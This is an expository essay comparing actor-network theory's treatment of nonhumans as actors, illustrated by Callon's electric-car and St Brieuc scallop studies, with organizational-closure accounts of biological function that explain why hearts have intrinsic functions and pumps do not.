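# Actor-network theory and organizational closure: two accounts of agency and machine function

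## What do the two theories disagree about?

Actor-network theory is a sociological approach that researchers in Paris developed in the 1980s to study science and technology. Its best-known figures are Bruno Latour, Michel Callon, John Law and Madeleine Akrich. They describe people, machines, animals and texts as participants in a single web of relations, and they hold that any participant acts when it changes what the others do. Organizational theories of life come from theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology. Their proponents hold that a living thing differs from other things because it continually produces and repairs itself, and that only such a system can act on its own behalf or have parts with purposes of their own.

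The two theories disagree most visibly about machines. An actor-network theorist can call a water pump an actor, whereas a theorist of organizational closure holds that the pump does nothing on its own behalf and has a function only because somebody wants water moved.

### Where actor-network theory came from

Callon, Latour and others developed actor-network theory, also called the "sociology of translation", at the Centre de sociologie de l'innovation in the 1980s, according to the center's *About the CSI*. The center dates from 1967 and is part of the École des Mines, an engineering school in Paris. Callon had trained as a civil engineer and then in economics. He joined the center in the late 1960s, worked on electric vehicles and became director in 1982, according to its obituary, *Michel Callon*. Latour sought him out in 1978 and took a post at the school four years later. Akrich, who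 arrived as a newly graduated engineer with almost no training in social science, recalls those years in *Drawing Bruno Together* (2023), by Akrich, Dijstelbloem and colleagues. In her account, Latour contributed the notion of the actant, and Callon contributed translation, the process by which one actor redefines what others want or do and comes to speak for them.

The group studied laboratories, engineering projects, and energy technologies in developing countries. Latour later described the theory as a response to puzzles that he and his colleagues had met in this fieldwork. The main puzzle was how to explain technology without resorting to social or technological determinism. Social determinists explain a technology by the interests and plans of the people and institutions behind it, while technological determinists treat technology as a force that develops by its own necessity and remakes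 society. Stalder (1997), in *Actor-Network-Theory and Communication Networks*, points out that both camps sharply separate society from technology and disagree only about which one drives the other.

Law (1992), in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*, argues that people who divide the world into the human and the technical assume what they should be finding out. He gives no general rule for which shapes the other, so researchers have to investigate in each case whether social relations shape a machine or a machine shapes social relations. Latour (1991), in *Technology is Society Made Durable*, argues that sociological theorists have trouble explaining why power lasts because they leave out the artifacts that make it last.

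Callon's account of the electric car in *Society in the Making* is an example of such a study. In the early 1970s, engineers at Électricité de France (EDF) proposed an electric vehicle, the VEL. They specified improved lead batteries for public transport, and later fuel cells that would take private cars up to 90 km/h, provided somebody developed a safe catalyst cheaper than platinum. They also specified a France in which consumers no longer wanted a car as a mark of status, a ministry subsidized towns that turned to electric traction, and Renault, which hoped to lead the European car industry, only supplied chassis and bodies. For three years nobody dared contradict them. Then the cheap catalysts turned out to contaminate quickly, which made the fuel cells unusable and eliminated the expected mass market. Renault's engineers added that the plan's zinc/air batteries would need service stations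 all over the country to change the spent electrolyte, and that the protest movements against the car had quieted down.

Callon lists electrons, catalysts, consumers and ministries side by side because the failure of any one of them could stop the project. He also finds no early phase in which the engineers solved purely technical problems and left society for later. The case is persuasive on that point, because "the technology failed" and "society was not ready" each leave out half of what stopped the VEL. It is weaker support for any claim about agency. Callon writes that the catalysts "refused to play their part", but a chemist could report the same contamination without the verb "refused".

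The choice is deliberate and follows from a rule that Callon called generalized symmetry, under which the analyst describes humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary. The theory therefore uses special terms. An *actant* is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. Law's example is the overhead projector he lectures with, which amplifies what he says and gives the students little chance to answer back, and so helps to make him the lecturer and them the audience. An *actor-network* (often just "network") is a set of linked people, things and texts that acts as one, and each member is itself a network. Law remarks that most people see a television as a single object until it breaks down, when they see a tangle of components and repairs. Latour (1997), in *On actor-network theory*, warns against taking "network" to mean a railway or telephone system, or a circle of acquaintances.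 An actor-network may be local, may have no fixed paths, and need not consist of people.

### Where organizational theories came from

The biologists who started the organizational closure tradition wanted to explain what makes a system alive. In the 1970s, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela answered with *autopoiesis*, a system's production of its own components and boundary. The standard example is a cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that keeps in the substances the chemistry depends on. Robert Rosen, Howard Pattee and Tibor Gánti developed related ideas in the same period. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) name all five as pioneers but call some of their formulations simplistic. They used these ideas to address the philosophical question of what it means for a part of an organism to have a function.

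Biologists say that the function of the heart is to pump blood. This statement is odd because it explains why hearts exist by citing one of their effects. It also implies a standard, since a heart that pumps badly is defective, whereas a stone isn't defective if it rolls badly. Philosophers call these features teleology (explanation by purpose) and normativity (there being a right and a wrong way for the thing to work), and they have tried for decades to account for both without appealing to a designer.

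Mossio and colleagues found two main strategies for defining biological function and thought neither sufficient. Some philosophers define a part's function as whatever it now contributes to some capacity of the whole. This definition describes the living animal, but it is too broad. It offers no principled way to tell systems whose parts have functions from systems whose parts have none, or a function from a lucky side effect. Others define function by evolutionary history, so the heart's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved earlier hearts. This makes sense of purpose and failure, but a statement about function then describes only the organism's ancestors, not the organism itself.

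The organizational answer starts from *self-maintenance*, a system's capacity to help maintain the conditions its existence depends on. A candle flame does this in a small way by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizing the wax and drawing in oxygen. Mossio and colleagues do not think the parts of a flame have functions, because they all feed into one pattern and none makes a contribution of its own. An organism, by contrast, builds distinct parts that each make a different contribution to maintaining the whole, which in turn maintains them. The theorists call this mutual dependence closure.

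### A heart and a pump

A heart and a pump that keeps groundwater out of a cellar both move liquid, and both can break. The heart moves blood, which brings nutrients to the cells and carries waste away. This helps keep the body alive, and the living body builds and repairs the heart. "Because it pumps blood" is therefore a fair answer to why there is a heart in this chest, and it holds within a single lifetime, without reference to ancestors. The pump keeps the cellar dry, but a dry cellar doesn't make or repair pumps. A factory made the pump and the householder replaces its seals, both because somebody wants a dry cellar.

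The heart's function is *intrinsic* because it depends on what the heart does for the system it belongs to, regardless of what an outside user wants from it. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, similarly define a trait's function as its contribution to maintaining an organization that in turn maintains the trait. The pump's function is *extrinsic* because it depends on the purposes of a designer or user. A weak heart is defective by the standard of what the body needs to survive, even if no physician ever examines it. A seized pump is defective by its owner's standard, so if he decides to keep it as a doorstop, it no longer counts as defective.

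The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The householder mends the pump because it works, so the pump's effects help explain, through the householder, why it is still there. Mossio and colleagues accept indirect explanations of this kind for parts of the body. A nose, they say, may have the secondary function of supporting eyeglasses, within a way of life that includes them. They expected their account to cover artifacts too but left that case for later work, so the verdict on the pump given here applies their conditions to an object they did not discuss.

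### Three points in dispute

The two theories disagree first about what it takes to be an agent. For Latour an actant can "literally be anything", provided that others grant it to be the source of an action. The definition doesn't require intention, and he says that the theory contains no model of what a human being can do. The editors' note at the head of Latour's *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explains that the behavior of artifacts often has a role comparable to that of people in a negotiation, and that nobody in the school supposes machines think and decide as people do. Organizational theorists require an agent to be a system that maintains itself and is the source of its interactions with its surroundings, whereas a stone or a catalyst merely takes part in them. The disagreement is partly verbal, because the two schools could agree on every fact about the VEL's catalysts and still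 differ on whether to call them actors. It is more than verbal if calling something an actor has consequences, for instance about who bears responsibility or whose interests count. Law tries to prevent that inference by saying that finding no fundamental difference between people and objects is a stance for analysis and not an ethical position.

Even when the two theories agree that someone is an agent, they disagree about where that agent ends. Law writes that without his computer, colleagues, office, books and telephone he would no longer be a sociologist who writes papers and gives lectures, and he concludes that an actor never resides in a body alone. Latour generalizes this, writing that a network "has no outside" and that the only question to ask is whether two elements are connected. For organizational theorists, the system makes its own boundary. They can agree with Law that an agent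 depends on such things, but they deny that this dependence makes those things part of the agent. An animal dies without oxygen, for example, yet Mossio and colleagues class oxygen, food and gravity as useful to the organism but not functional in it, because the organism does not produce them.

The two theories still disagree about whether a machine can have a function of its own. Law describes a machine as a set of roles, some filled by technical materials and others by operators, users and repairers. On that description it is unclear what "its own" could mean, because the householder who wants the cellar dry is already part of the network that makes up the pump. The organizational theorist places him outside the pump and says that its function is borrowed. Brey (2005) distinguishes realists, who think that artifacts have inherent properties, from social constructivists, who think that artifacts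 have only the properties people attribute to them, and he treats actor-network theory as a hybrid distinct from both. The organizational theorist is a realist about the function of hearts, but the organizational account of pumps is close to social constructivism, which actor-network theorists set out to leave behind.

Hardly anyone in either school has debated these points with the other. Mossio and colleagues respond to philosophers of biology and draw on thermodynamics, while Latour responds to sociologists and draws on semiotics, the study of signs. Both cite the chemist Ilya Prigogine, but for different reasons. Mossio and colleagues use his physics of structures that persist only while energy flows through them. Latour mentions him in passing to support the idea that order is the exception and needs explaining. Stalder is one of the few people to read actor-network theory alongside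 systems theory and biology. He did so in an exploratory paper, written as a doctoral student, to adapt the theory to computer networks. Any comparison of the two schools must therefore rely mostly on texts written for other purposes.

Latour says that actor-network theory is no more a theory of action than cartography is a theory of the shape of coastlines. When he calls actors infinitely pliable, he is describing what an observer must assume in order to record them, not making a claim about any real actor. On this reading, he could call a cellar pump an actor and a biologist would have almost nothing to disagree with. But in the same essay he concedes that a method that only records associations explains nothing, and he answers this objection by claiming that actants really are networks. That is a claim about what things are, and organizational theorists have reason to deny it, because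 they say that an organism draws a boundary between itself and everything else.

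## How does actor-network theory treat things as actors?

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) set out generalized symmetry and two companion rules in a study of three marine biologists who tried to farm scallops off the north coast of Brittany. He used the project's articles, reports and meeting records, and about twenty interviews with leading participants.

### Three rules for the analyst

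Callon begins by objecting to how other sociologists of science explain scientific disputes. They decline to take sides about nature, and they do not say that the winner won because he was right, since that would praise the victory without explaining it. Yet they explain the outcome by social classes, professions or norms, as though nobody disputed those. Callon replies that sociologists disagree about society as stubbornly as other scientists disagree about nature, so society is no more settled a basis for an explanation. A sociologist also cannot look up what the parties to a dispute want. Callon asks who could have told anyone what Renault really wanted when EDF announced the electric car.

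Callon's rule of *agnosticism* extends the sociologists' impartiality from claims about nature to claims about society. The analyst may not assume that he knows better than the people he studies what their society consists of, or fix a participant's identity while the participants are still arguing about it. For example, the biologists in Brittany wrote of "the fishermen" as a group with one long-term interest, and Callon does not call this an illusion, even though the fishermen later failed to behave like such a group.

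*Generalized symmetry* requires an analyst to use the same vocabulary for the technical and social parts of a story. An analyst who speaks of negotiation and betrayal among fishermen must be willing to speak of them among scallops. Callon says that any number of vocabularies would do, and that his own narrative is "no more, but no less valid, than any other".

Under the principle of *free association*, the analyst must not assume a boundary between natural and social events. The analyst follows the people in a dispute from fishing ports to ocean currents and back, and records whatever they connect. If they end up drawing a boundary, the analyst can then report where they drew it.

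### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

In the 1970s the scallop stock at Brest collapsed. Starfish ate the scallops, a run of hard winters cooled the water, and boats dredged all year round. Stocks in St Brieuc Bay fell more slowly. The bay had fewer predators, and boats stayed in port for half the year because its scallops lose their coral, the orange roe that customers like, in spring and summer.

At a conference in Brest in 1972, three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for ocean research, reported on a trip to Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, and scallop larvae attached themselves to these, or "anchored", and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then scattered the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. Nobody knew whether the Breton species, *Pecten maximus*, would anchor in the same way. Biologists had barely studied it,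 and the fishermen had seen only the adults in their dredges.

Callon calls what the researchers did next translation. He divides it into four "moments", which overlap in practice.

In *problematization*, the researchers asked in their reports whether *Pecten maximus* anchors, and they described three parties with a stake in the answer. The fishermen would ruin themselves if they kept taking every shellfish, but they understood their long-term interest. The scientific colleagues knew nothing about these scallops and wanted to know more. The scallops would "accept" a shelter that let them survive and multiply. On this description, none of the three could get what it wanted unless the researchers' question was answered. Callon calls such a position an *obligatory passage point*, a place in the network that others have to go through to reach their own goals.

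All this existed only on paper. In *interessement*, a word Callon traces to the Latin for "to be in between", the researchers put devices between their intended allies and anything else that might claim them. For the larvae, the device was a line of collectors, fine-netted bags containing something to anchor to. The bags let water through, kept young scallops in and starfish out, and protected the larvae from currents and the fishermen's dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, the researchers used meetings, graphs of the falling stock and the "spectacular" Japanese results. For their colleagues, they used conference papers and a literature review that showed how little anyone knew.

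*Enrolment* is the moment at which the others take up the roles assigned to them. Callon describes the sea trials as the researchers' longest and hardest "negotiations". Four of the first six lines worked for a time. Larvae anchored best in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents are weakest, and in greater numbers within five meters of the seabed. Scallops grew slowly on straw, broom and vegetable horsehair because these materials packed too tightly for water to circulate. Although the counts never reached Japanese levels, the researchers' colleagues accepted that the larvae anchored, provided that the researchers credited earlier work that had predicted it. The fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion.

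A marine biologist would describe the work with the lines as adjusting an experiment, and that description would leave out no facts. Callon's vocabulary does group the choice of depth with the credit to predecessors, as concessions the researchers made to get their result, and a reader who considered the science and the sociology separately could miss that connection. But the vocabulary also blurs a difference, because the larvae, unlike the colleagues, set no condition.

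In *mobilization* a few come to stand for many. The researchers took the collectors to their laboratory in Brest, extracted the larvae in front of colleagues and counted them. They turned the counts into tables and curves, which were easier to take to conferences than the larvae. About a hundred larvae stood for all the scallops in the bay, a few delegates stood for the fishermen, and the colleagues who came to conferences stood for the whole specialty. Callon compares anchoring to voting and the count to the tallying of ballots. Philosophers call the step from some larvae to the species induction, and political scientists speak of spokesmen, but he thinks both raise the same question of whether the many will follow the few. In November 1974, in a lecture theater at the Oceanographic Center of Brest, the three researchers were able to say what scallops, fishermen and specialists were and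 what they wanted.

### How the alliance broke down

In the following years the researchers lowered their collectors again and brought them up empty. They blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease, and had to consider that the first anchorings might have been accidental. Meanwhile the scallops from the one good season were growing on the floor of the bay, in a reserve behind a concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, which Taylor (2005) dates to 1976, fishermen broke into the reserve and dredged it. Scallops fetch their highest prices at Christmas. The fishermen's delegates had promised to wait, but the fishermen overrode them without discussing it.

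Scientific colleagues, the researchers' laboratory director, and the organizations funding the work grew skeptical. The researchers redesigned the collectors and began a campaign to educate the fishermen. Callon ends his story there, but notes elsewhere in the paper that matters later improved. Within ten years of the conference there was a certified body of knowledge about the scallops, and the fishermen had become an organized group with privileges to defend. By 1984 they earned about £25,000 a year after expenses for five hours' work a week over six months.

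Callon uses one word, *dissidence*, for both the empty nets and the fishermen's raid. Each destroyed the researchers' claim to speak for one of the parties, and neither the larvae nor the fishermen had voiced an objection first. His explanations are less symmetrical. He gives the fishermen a motive, writing that they could no longer resist temptation and citing Keynes on people who prefer immediate satisfaction to a hypothetical reward. For the larvae he gives only a list of disturbances in the water, which he marks as the researchers' interpretation.

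Callon anticipated the charge that he was treating scallops as people, and in a note he tells readers not to "impute anthropomorphism" to his phrases. The reasons for the scallops' conduct may lie in their genes or in a divine plan, but it matters only that other actors define that conduct. The researchers expect scallops to attach themselves, just as they expect fishermen to follow their short-term interests, and Callon concludes, "They therefore act." In another note he makes the same point about starfish and currents, which can thwart an experiment without having motives. Callon deliberately uses a minimal notion of acting. The scallops are actors because the researchers based a plan on what scallops would do, and the plan failed when the scallops did something else.

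### Latour's test

Almost twenty years later, Latour (2005) offered a general test for whether something is an actor in *Reassembling the Social*. The book begins with the word "social", which he says most sociologists use for a special kind of stuff, a social context or social force that explains what economics or psychology cannot. He uses it for a trail of associations between things that are not themselves social. On that definition, a sociologist who traces how a household keeps its cellar dry has no reason to consider only the people.

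Latour counts a thing as an actor if it makes a difference to the course of some other agent's action and if there is a trial in which somebody could detect that difference. Hitting a nail with a hammer is plainly a different activity from hitting it without one, and the same is true of boiling water with and without a kettle, so the hammer and the kettle are actors. A thing can be an actor without causing the action, because Latour finds many intermediate cases between causing something and doing nothing. For example, a thing may allow, encourage, suggest or block what people do.

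Without the requirement of a trial, the test would be empty. The tides of St Brieuc Bay pass because the researchers counted more larvae where the currents were weak. A "social force" that someone invokes to explain the Christmas raid doesn't pass until they can show what would have gone differently without it. Hammers therefore pass, while some explanations that sociologists favor may not. The test doesn't rank the things that pass, since a thing either makes a detectable difference or doesn't. Whether making a difference is enough for agency is a separate dispute.

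Latour also distinguishes two ways of taking part in an action. An *intermediary* carries a force or a meaning without changing it, so anyone who knows the input can predict the output. A *mediator* changes what it carries, so the input is a poor guide to the output. The same object can be an intermediary at one time and a mediator at another. A working computer is an intermediary, however complicated it is inside, but it becomes a mediator when it breaks down. An ordinary conversation can be a chain of mediators, because each speaker may take it in an unexpected direction.

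The collectors illustrate the contrast between intermediaries and mediators, although Latour does not use them for it. The researchers brought the Japanese method home as an intermediary, as if they could simply hang up the bags and harvest scallops. In the bay it turned out to be a mediator, because the depth, the tide and the stuffing of the bags all changed the result. Callon's paper uses "intermediary" loosely for every link in a chain of representation, including those that turn larvae into graphs. But the school already shared the idea behind the later contrast. Latour (1999) complained that people had come to understand "network" as transport without deformation, the opposite of the series of transformations that he and his colleagues had meant. He proposed to stop using the word in that sense.

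The test for being an actor does not exactly match the contrast between intermediaries and mediators. A cellar pump in good order is an intermediary, since water goes in at one end and comes out at the other. It also passes the test, because without it the householder would have to bail with a bucket. One way to reconcile them is to use the test to decide what belongs in the description, and the contrast to decide how much explanation each item needs. The pump then always belongs in the account of the dry cellar, but it needs little explanation until it seizes.

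### A rule of method or a claim about what exists?

"Things are actors" can be advice to researchers or a statement about the world, and a person may accept the advice but reject the statement. Sayes (2014), in *Actor–Network Theory and methodology*, distinguishes the different meanings that actor-network theorists have given the phrase. Latour (2014), in *A useful clarification about non-humans and ANT*, recommended the article as "very balanced".

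Actor-network theory treats nonhumans as actors in four senses. First, they are a condition of human society. Without walls, tools and documents, people would have to renew their ties face to face every day, and no large society would last. Few sociologists would deny this. Second, a nonhuman can be what Latour calls a mediator, a thing that changes what passes through it. Whether a given thing does so has to be investigated case by case. Third, nonhumans are members of moral and political associations, because people hand over tasks and obligations to them, as a town does when it lays a speed bump to slow drivers. This is more contentious, since a speed bump, unlike the town council, cannot be held responsible for anything. Fourth, a nonhuman is a gathering of actors from other times and places. A hammer, for example, brings together a mine, a forest and a factory, though none of them is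 present where it is used.

None of these senses requires the thing to intend anything. Sayes concludes that actor-network theory uses a minimal notion of agency as part of its method. Researchers who adopt it commit to finding out what nonhumans contribute without deciding the answer beforehand. This reading fits Callon's remark that his vocabulary is no more valid than others and his refusal to say why scallops behave as they do.

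Other readers take the theory to be a view about reality. Elder-Vass, in the encyclopedia entry *Actor-network theory*, classes it as a broadly philosophical approach with implications for research, not as a research method or methodology. *Working with Substance* presents it as a variety of "bundle" theory, the metaphysical view that an object is nothing more than a bundle of other items. On that reading, entities have no inherent qualities, and each particular thing is an effect of its network.

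Callon's paper also has support for this side. He writes that social and natural "reality" is a result of negotiation over who may speak for whom, and that if the mobilization succeeds, *Pecten maximus* exists as a species that anchors itself. This goes well beyond advice about vocabulary, and his own story counts against it. By November 1974 the colleagues were convinced, the fishermen's delegates had agreed and nobody contested the researchers' claim. If agreement among spokesmen were enough to make *Pecten maximus* a species that anchors, the larvae should have gone on anchoring, but they did not. Callon can reply that the scallops were a party to the negotiation and withdrew. But then the agreement failed because of something about scallops and seawater that did not depend on what anyone in Brest said about them. The scallop study supports the rule of method far better than it supports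 the claim that things are only what their networks make them.

### Epistemological chicken

The sociologists of science Collins and Yearley (1992) questioned actor-network theory's method in *Epistemological chicken*. The title refers to the game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. They thought that schools in their field were similarly competing to see who dared to give up the most certainties. Their two main targets were Callon's study of scallops and Latour's essay on an automatic door closer, which examines how people hand tasks to machines.

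Harry Collins, who had studied how physicists argued over gravitational waves, worked by the rule that a sociologist should treat the natural world as though it did not affect our perception of it. Under this rule, the sociologist cannot explain a belief by its truth and must look for what persuaded people. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* describes Collins as a "sociological foundationalist". The label suits him, because his rule leaves society as the only basis for explanation, which is the asymmetry Callon had complained of.

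Collins and Yearley objected to Callon's claim that the researchers could not have established their fact without "the complicity of the scallops", any more than they could have without the fishermen's. They argued that Callon could have only two grounds for saying this. He may be repeating what the researchers reported, in which case the scallops enter the story only as something people talked about, and he has written ordinary sociology in an unusual vocabulary. Or he may be telling readers on his own authority what the scallops did. But finding that out requires studying scallops, and readers have no reason to believe a sociologist about it unless he knows more marine biology than the marine biologists. In both cases, scientists regain their position as the only people who can say what nature did. Collins and Yearley concluded that the theory sounded radical but was conservative in effect.

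Callon's text supports his critics more than he acknowledges in his reply. He writes that whether anchorage exists can be settled only at the end of the story, and that "it is the three researchers who reveal this". He adds that his account contains no actor that the researchers did not invoke. In a note he mentions a quarrel between the fishermen, who said scallops can move across the seabed, and the specialists, who denied it. Video film persuaded the fishermen that currents moved the scallops, and Callon reports the specialists' conclusion as the result.

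Callon and Latour (1992), in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, rejected the terms of the dilemma. They argued that their critics, Collins and Yearley, could imagine only a single line with nature at one end and society at the other, so any step away from social explanation looked to them like surrender to the scientists. Callon and Latour wanted to explain how both ends come about through the work of people who tie things and allies together. They denied attributing intentions to things or treating people as mechanisms. They used one set of terms for both to avoid deciding beforehand which terms belonged to which. They said Collins and Yearley were the ones who left nature to the scientists, by keeping only society for themselves. Collins and Yearley replied in *Journey into space*, in the same volume.

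Collins and Yearley have the stronger argument about knowledge. Callon has access to the larvae only through the researchers, and an account of how networks form does not change that. He could have interviewed the fishermen who raided the reserve, so he depends on the researchers more for what he says about the larvae than for what he says about the fishermen, whatever vocabulary he uses.

Their own rule handles the empty nets badly, though. The researchers wanted the larvae to anchor, their colleagues already believed that they did, and the funders had put money into the project, so no social factor would lead anyone to expect empty nets. A sociologist who must treat nature as though it had no influence on what the researchers saw can describe how they interpreted the empty nets, but cannot explain why the nets were empty. Callon can include the larvae's failure to anchor in his explanation.

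A historian doesn't need the symmetrical vocabulary to report that the researchers tried again and the larvae did not attach. The vocabulary is useful as a check on the writer, who might otherwise treat the empty nets as a brute fact and the fishermen's raid as a moral failing, and not notice that both did the same damage to the same plan. Using the same words for larvae and fishermen gives no reason to think that they do the same kind of thing when they upset a plan, and Callon and Latour say they never meant that it did. Calling the larvae agents in a stronger sense than the one in Callon's notes would require evidence about larvae, and all such evidence in his study came from the biologists.

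## How does a self-producing organization give its parts functions?

The scallop larvae that upset the researchers' plans in St Brieuc Bay were also growing. They took in food and turned it into shell and flesh, and they would have died if they had stopped. The collectors did nothing like this. Actor-network theorists can describe the episode without mentioning this difference, but organizational theorists begin with it.

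### Autopoiesis

In a cell, the standard example of autopoiesis, the chemistry and the membrane depend on each other. Enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) make new enzymes and the fatty molecules needed to renew the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) places all living things in the class of autopoietic systems and illustrates the class with a computer simulation of a minimal case. *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013) traces the underlying idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that the parts of an organism produce one another and that each exists for the sake of the rest.

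Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, thought Maturana and Varela had left their central idea too vague, because they had not specified which constituents form the loop or how the loop relates to the energy and matter that flow through every organism. These details matter because many loops in nature are not alive. In the water cycle, for example, seawater evaporates, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea.

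Montévil and Mossio drew on two earlier theorists to explain what is special about the loop in an organism. Robert Rosen had distinguished what a thing is made from, such as the flour in a loaf, from what makes it, such as the baker. He held that a system is alive if and only if it produces everything that does the making within it. Stuart Kauffman had compared organisms with engines. An engine's cylinder channels expanding gas into useful work, but somebody has to supply the cylinder. An organism uses some of its work to build and repair the structures that channel its energy.

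### Constraints and their time scales

Montévil and Mossio use the word *constraint* for whatever plays the part of the baker or the cylinder. Suppose that A turns into B. C is a constraint on this process, at a time scale τ (roughly, the time the process takes), if it meets two conditions:

- B comes out differently when C acts on the process than when it does not.
- The features of C that make this difference are the same after the process as before it.

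Blood vessels meet both conditions. They bring oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would spread through the body by diffusion. A resting adult's blood takes about a minute to circulate, and the vessels keep their shape during that time. Over weeks their shape may change, since the body grows new vessels. Something is therefore a constraint only in relation to a process and the time that process takes.

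In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one molecule of the enzyme lactase splits a molecule of lactose, or milk sugar, in a small fraction of a second. The enzyme changes when it binds the sugar, but it counts as a constraint over the whole reaction because by the end it has released the products and returned to its initial state. Over much longer periods it decays, and the cell has to replace it.

Ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins, make replacement lactase by reading a strand of messenger RNA and linking amino acids in the corresponding order. The lactase chain is about a thousand amino acids long, and a ribosome in a fast-growing bacterium adds about fifteen a second, so one chain takes about a minute. This uses up amino acids but leaves the ribosome and the RNA unchanged. Lactase is therefore a constraint on the splitting of sugar over a fraction of a second, but over a minute it is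 a product, and the ribosome and the RNA are constraints on making it.

Montévil and Mossio call this relation *dependence*. One constraint depends on a second if the second constrains a process that produces or repairs the features the first needs to work. The constraint that maintains the other need not be the slower of the two. For example, bone-forming cells make alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that helps bone mineralize, and mineralization takes longer than making the enzyme. The supply of the enzyme holds steady while the bone hardens, although single molecules come and go.

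The heart looks like a counterexample, because it gives energy to the blood, and a constraint is not supposed to be used up by the process it channels. Montévil and Mossio reply by distinguishing the heart's chemical fuel from its architecture. The fuel in the muscle cells is part of the process, and each beat uses some of it up. The architecture, meaning the heart's fibers, the geometry of its chambers and its electrical wiring, is nearly the same after a beat as before it, and this is the constraint that turns chemical energy into moving blood. The answer is consistent, but it means that a biologist must settle which process she is describing, and how long it takes, before she can determine which parts of an organ have functions.

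### Closure of constraints

A set of constraints is *closed* if every constraint in it depends directly on at least one other member and has at least one other member that depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two closed sets, so that the definition picks out one system and not two neighbors. "Directly" means that the maintaining constraint acts on the last process to shape the feature. For example, messenger RNA directly affects how many molecules of an enzyme an animal cell makes, but it affects their folded shape only indirectly, because other proteins work on the shape afterward.

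If constraint 2 depends on constraint 3, constraint 3 on constraint 4, and constraint 4 on constraint 2, the three form a closed set. Another constraint that helps to maintain constraint 4 is outside the set if none of the three maintains it. A constraint that the three maintain is also outside the set if it does not help to maintain any of them.

If the three constraints work at time scales τ2, τ3 and τ4, the differences around the ring must cancel out:

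(τ2 − τ3) + (τ3 − τ4) + (τ4 − τ2) = 0

Unless all three time scales are equal, some constraints in the ring depend on slower ones and some on faster ones. This is why Montévil and Mossio say that closure always spans several time scales. In an adult mammal, these range from a fraction of a second for nerve signals to a large part of a lifetime for the upkeep of bone.

The water cycle fails this test because it does not produce the structures that direct it. Clouds turn into rain and rain into rivers, so no stage persists to channel the others, and the cycle does not make the sun or the ground that shape it. An organism also needs a constant supply of matter and energy, but it passes because it produces the structures that direct this supply.

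### From closure to function

Mossio and colleagues had used an earlier and looser version of closure in 2009 to define function. On their account, a type of trait has a function in a system if it meets three conditions, which can be named for what they require:

- *Contribution*: the trait helps to maintain the organization of the system.
- *Production*: that organization helps to produce and maintain the trait.
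- *Differentiation*: the system produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets the first two conditions because it helps keep alive the body that repairs it. It meets the third because the body also makes lungs, kidneys and other organs that contribute in different ways. Montévil and Mossio later put the same idea in terms of constraints, so that performing a function means acting as a constraint within a closed set.

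In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that explains a thing by its effect. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Mossio and colleagues adopt this pattern and add a physical loop. The heart's pumping today keeps the body alive, and the living body replaces the heart's worn proteins tomorrow. The effect doesn't act backward in time, because the pumping explains why the heart continues to exist, not why it first appeared. The loop therefore can't explain why an embryo grows a heart, since the heart forms before it has pumped anything. That explanation presumably lies in evolution.

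Mossio and colleagues derive the standard by which a heart can fail from the same loop. A self-maintaining system exists only as long as its activity goes on in certain ways, so the conditions for its existence set a standard for its parts that no observer has to choose. They add that an organism may have more than one way of maintaining itself. Nobody survives without circulating blood, but people who lose their sight can survive by finding other ways to get food and move around, which shifts them to a different pattern of self-maintenance. Their eyes are defective by the standard of the earlier pattern, in which sight played a part.

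A defective trait satisfies the conditions of production and differentiation but not contribution. The sound of the heartbeat usually doesn't contribute either, but it is a harmless side effect because it doesn't stop the heart from pumping. It could acquire a secondary function where doctors use it for diagnosis and so help keep the heart going.

If a trait must contribute in order to have a function, a heart that no longer contributes seems to have lost its function, and so isn't failing at anything. Mossio and colleagues avoid this problem by attaching functions to types of traits in classes of systems, so that a failing heart still falls under the standard for human hearts. But they sort systems into classes by their organization, and a failing body's organization is breaking down. Something else must keep the body in its class, such as its resemblance to healthy bodies or its own earlier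 state. The account can probably use either, but then the standard doesn't come wholly from how the body is working now.

A more general doubt is whether a part is supposed to do something just because the system would cease to exist otherwise. A skeptic can grant that the body dies if the heart stops and still ask why dying counts as going wrong. Organizational theorists have shown that it is not arbitrary to judge parts by whether they keep the system in existence, since the parts belong to that system, but they have not shown that the parts ought to do so.

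### Why a flame has no functional parts

A candle flame helps to maintain itself, which Mossio and colleagues called closure in 2009. They accepted that the effects of the combustion reactions partly explain the reactions themselves. They also accepted that the flame has a norm in their sense, because it must keep behaving this way or go out.

On the organizational account, the parts of a candle flame have no functions because the flame lacks differentiation. The flame heats, vaporizes wax and draws in air, but no part of it does one of these things while another part does the rest. It contains many kinds of molecules, but differentiation requires a system to build distinct structures with different jobs, as a cell does when its membrane holds concentrations steady while its DNA serves as a template for proteins. The wick is a distinct structure and channels melted wax, but the flame did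 not make it and is slowly burning it.

This argument, from 2009, came before closure was defined in terms of constraints. The flame counted as closed then, but it doesn't under the 2015 definition if its overall pattern is its only constraint, because that constraint has no other to depend on. Differentiation, previously a separate requirement, is now part of the definition of closure. The flame's parts have no functions under either definition, though Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, still treat it as controversial whether such systems have a simpler form of self-determination.

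### Why a pump fails the test

A pump has plenty of differentiated parts, but it lacks closure for a different reason. Over a single stroke, the cellar pump's casing and valve both direct the water and remain unchanged, so each is a constraint by Montévil and Mossio's definition. But nothing in the pump makes or repairs the valve, so the chain of dependence leads out to the factory and the householder and does not return to the pump's parts.

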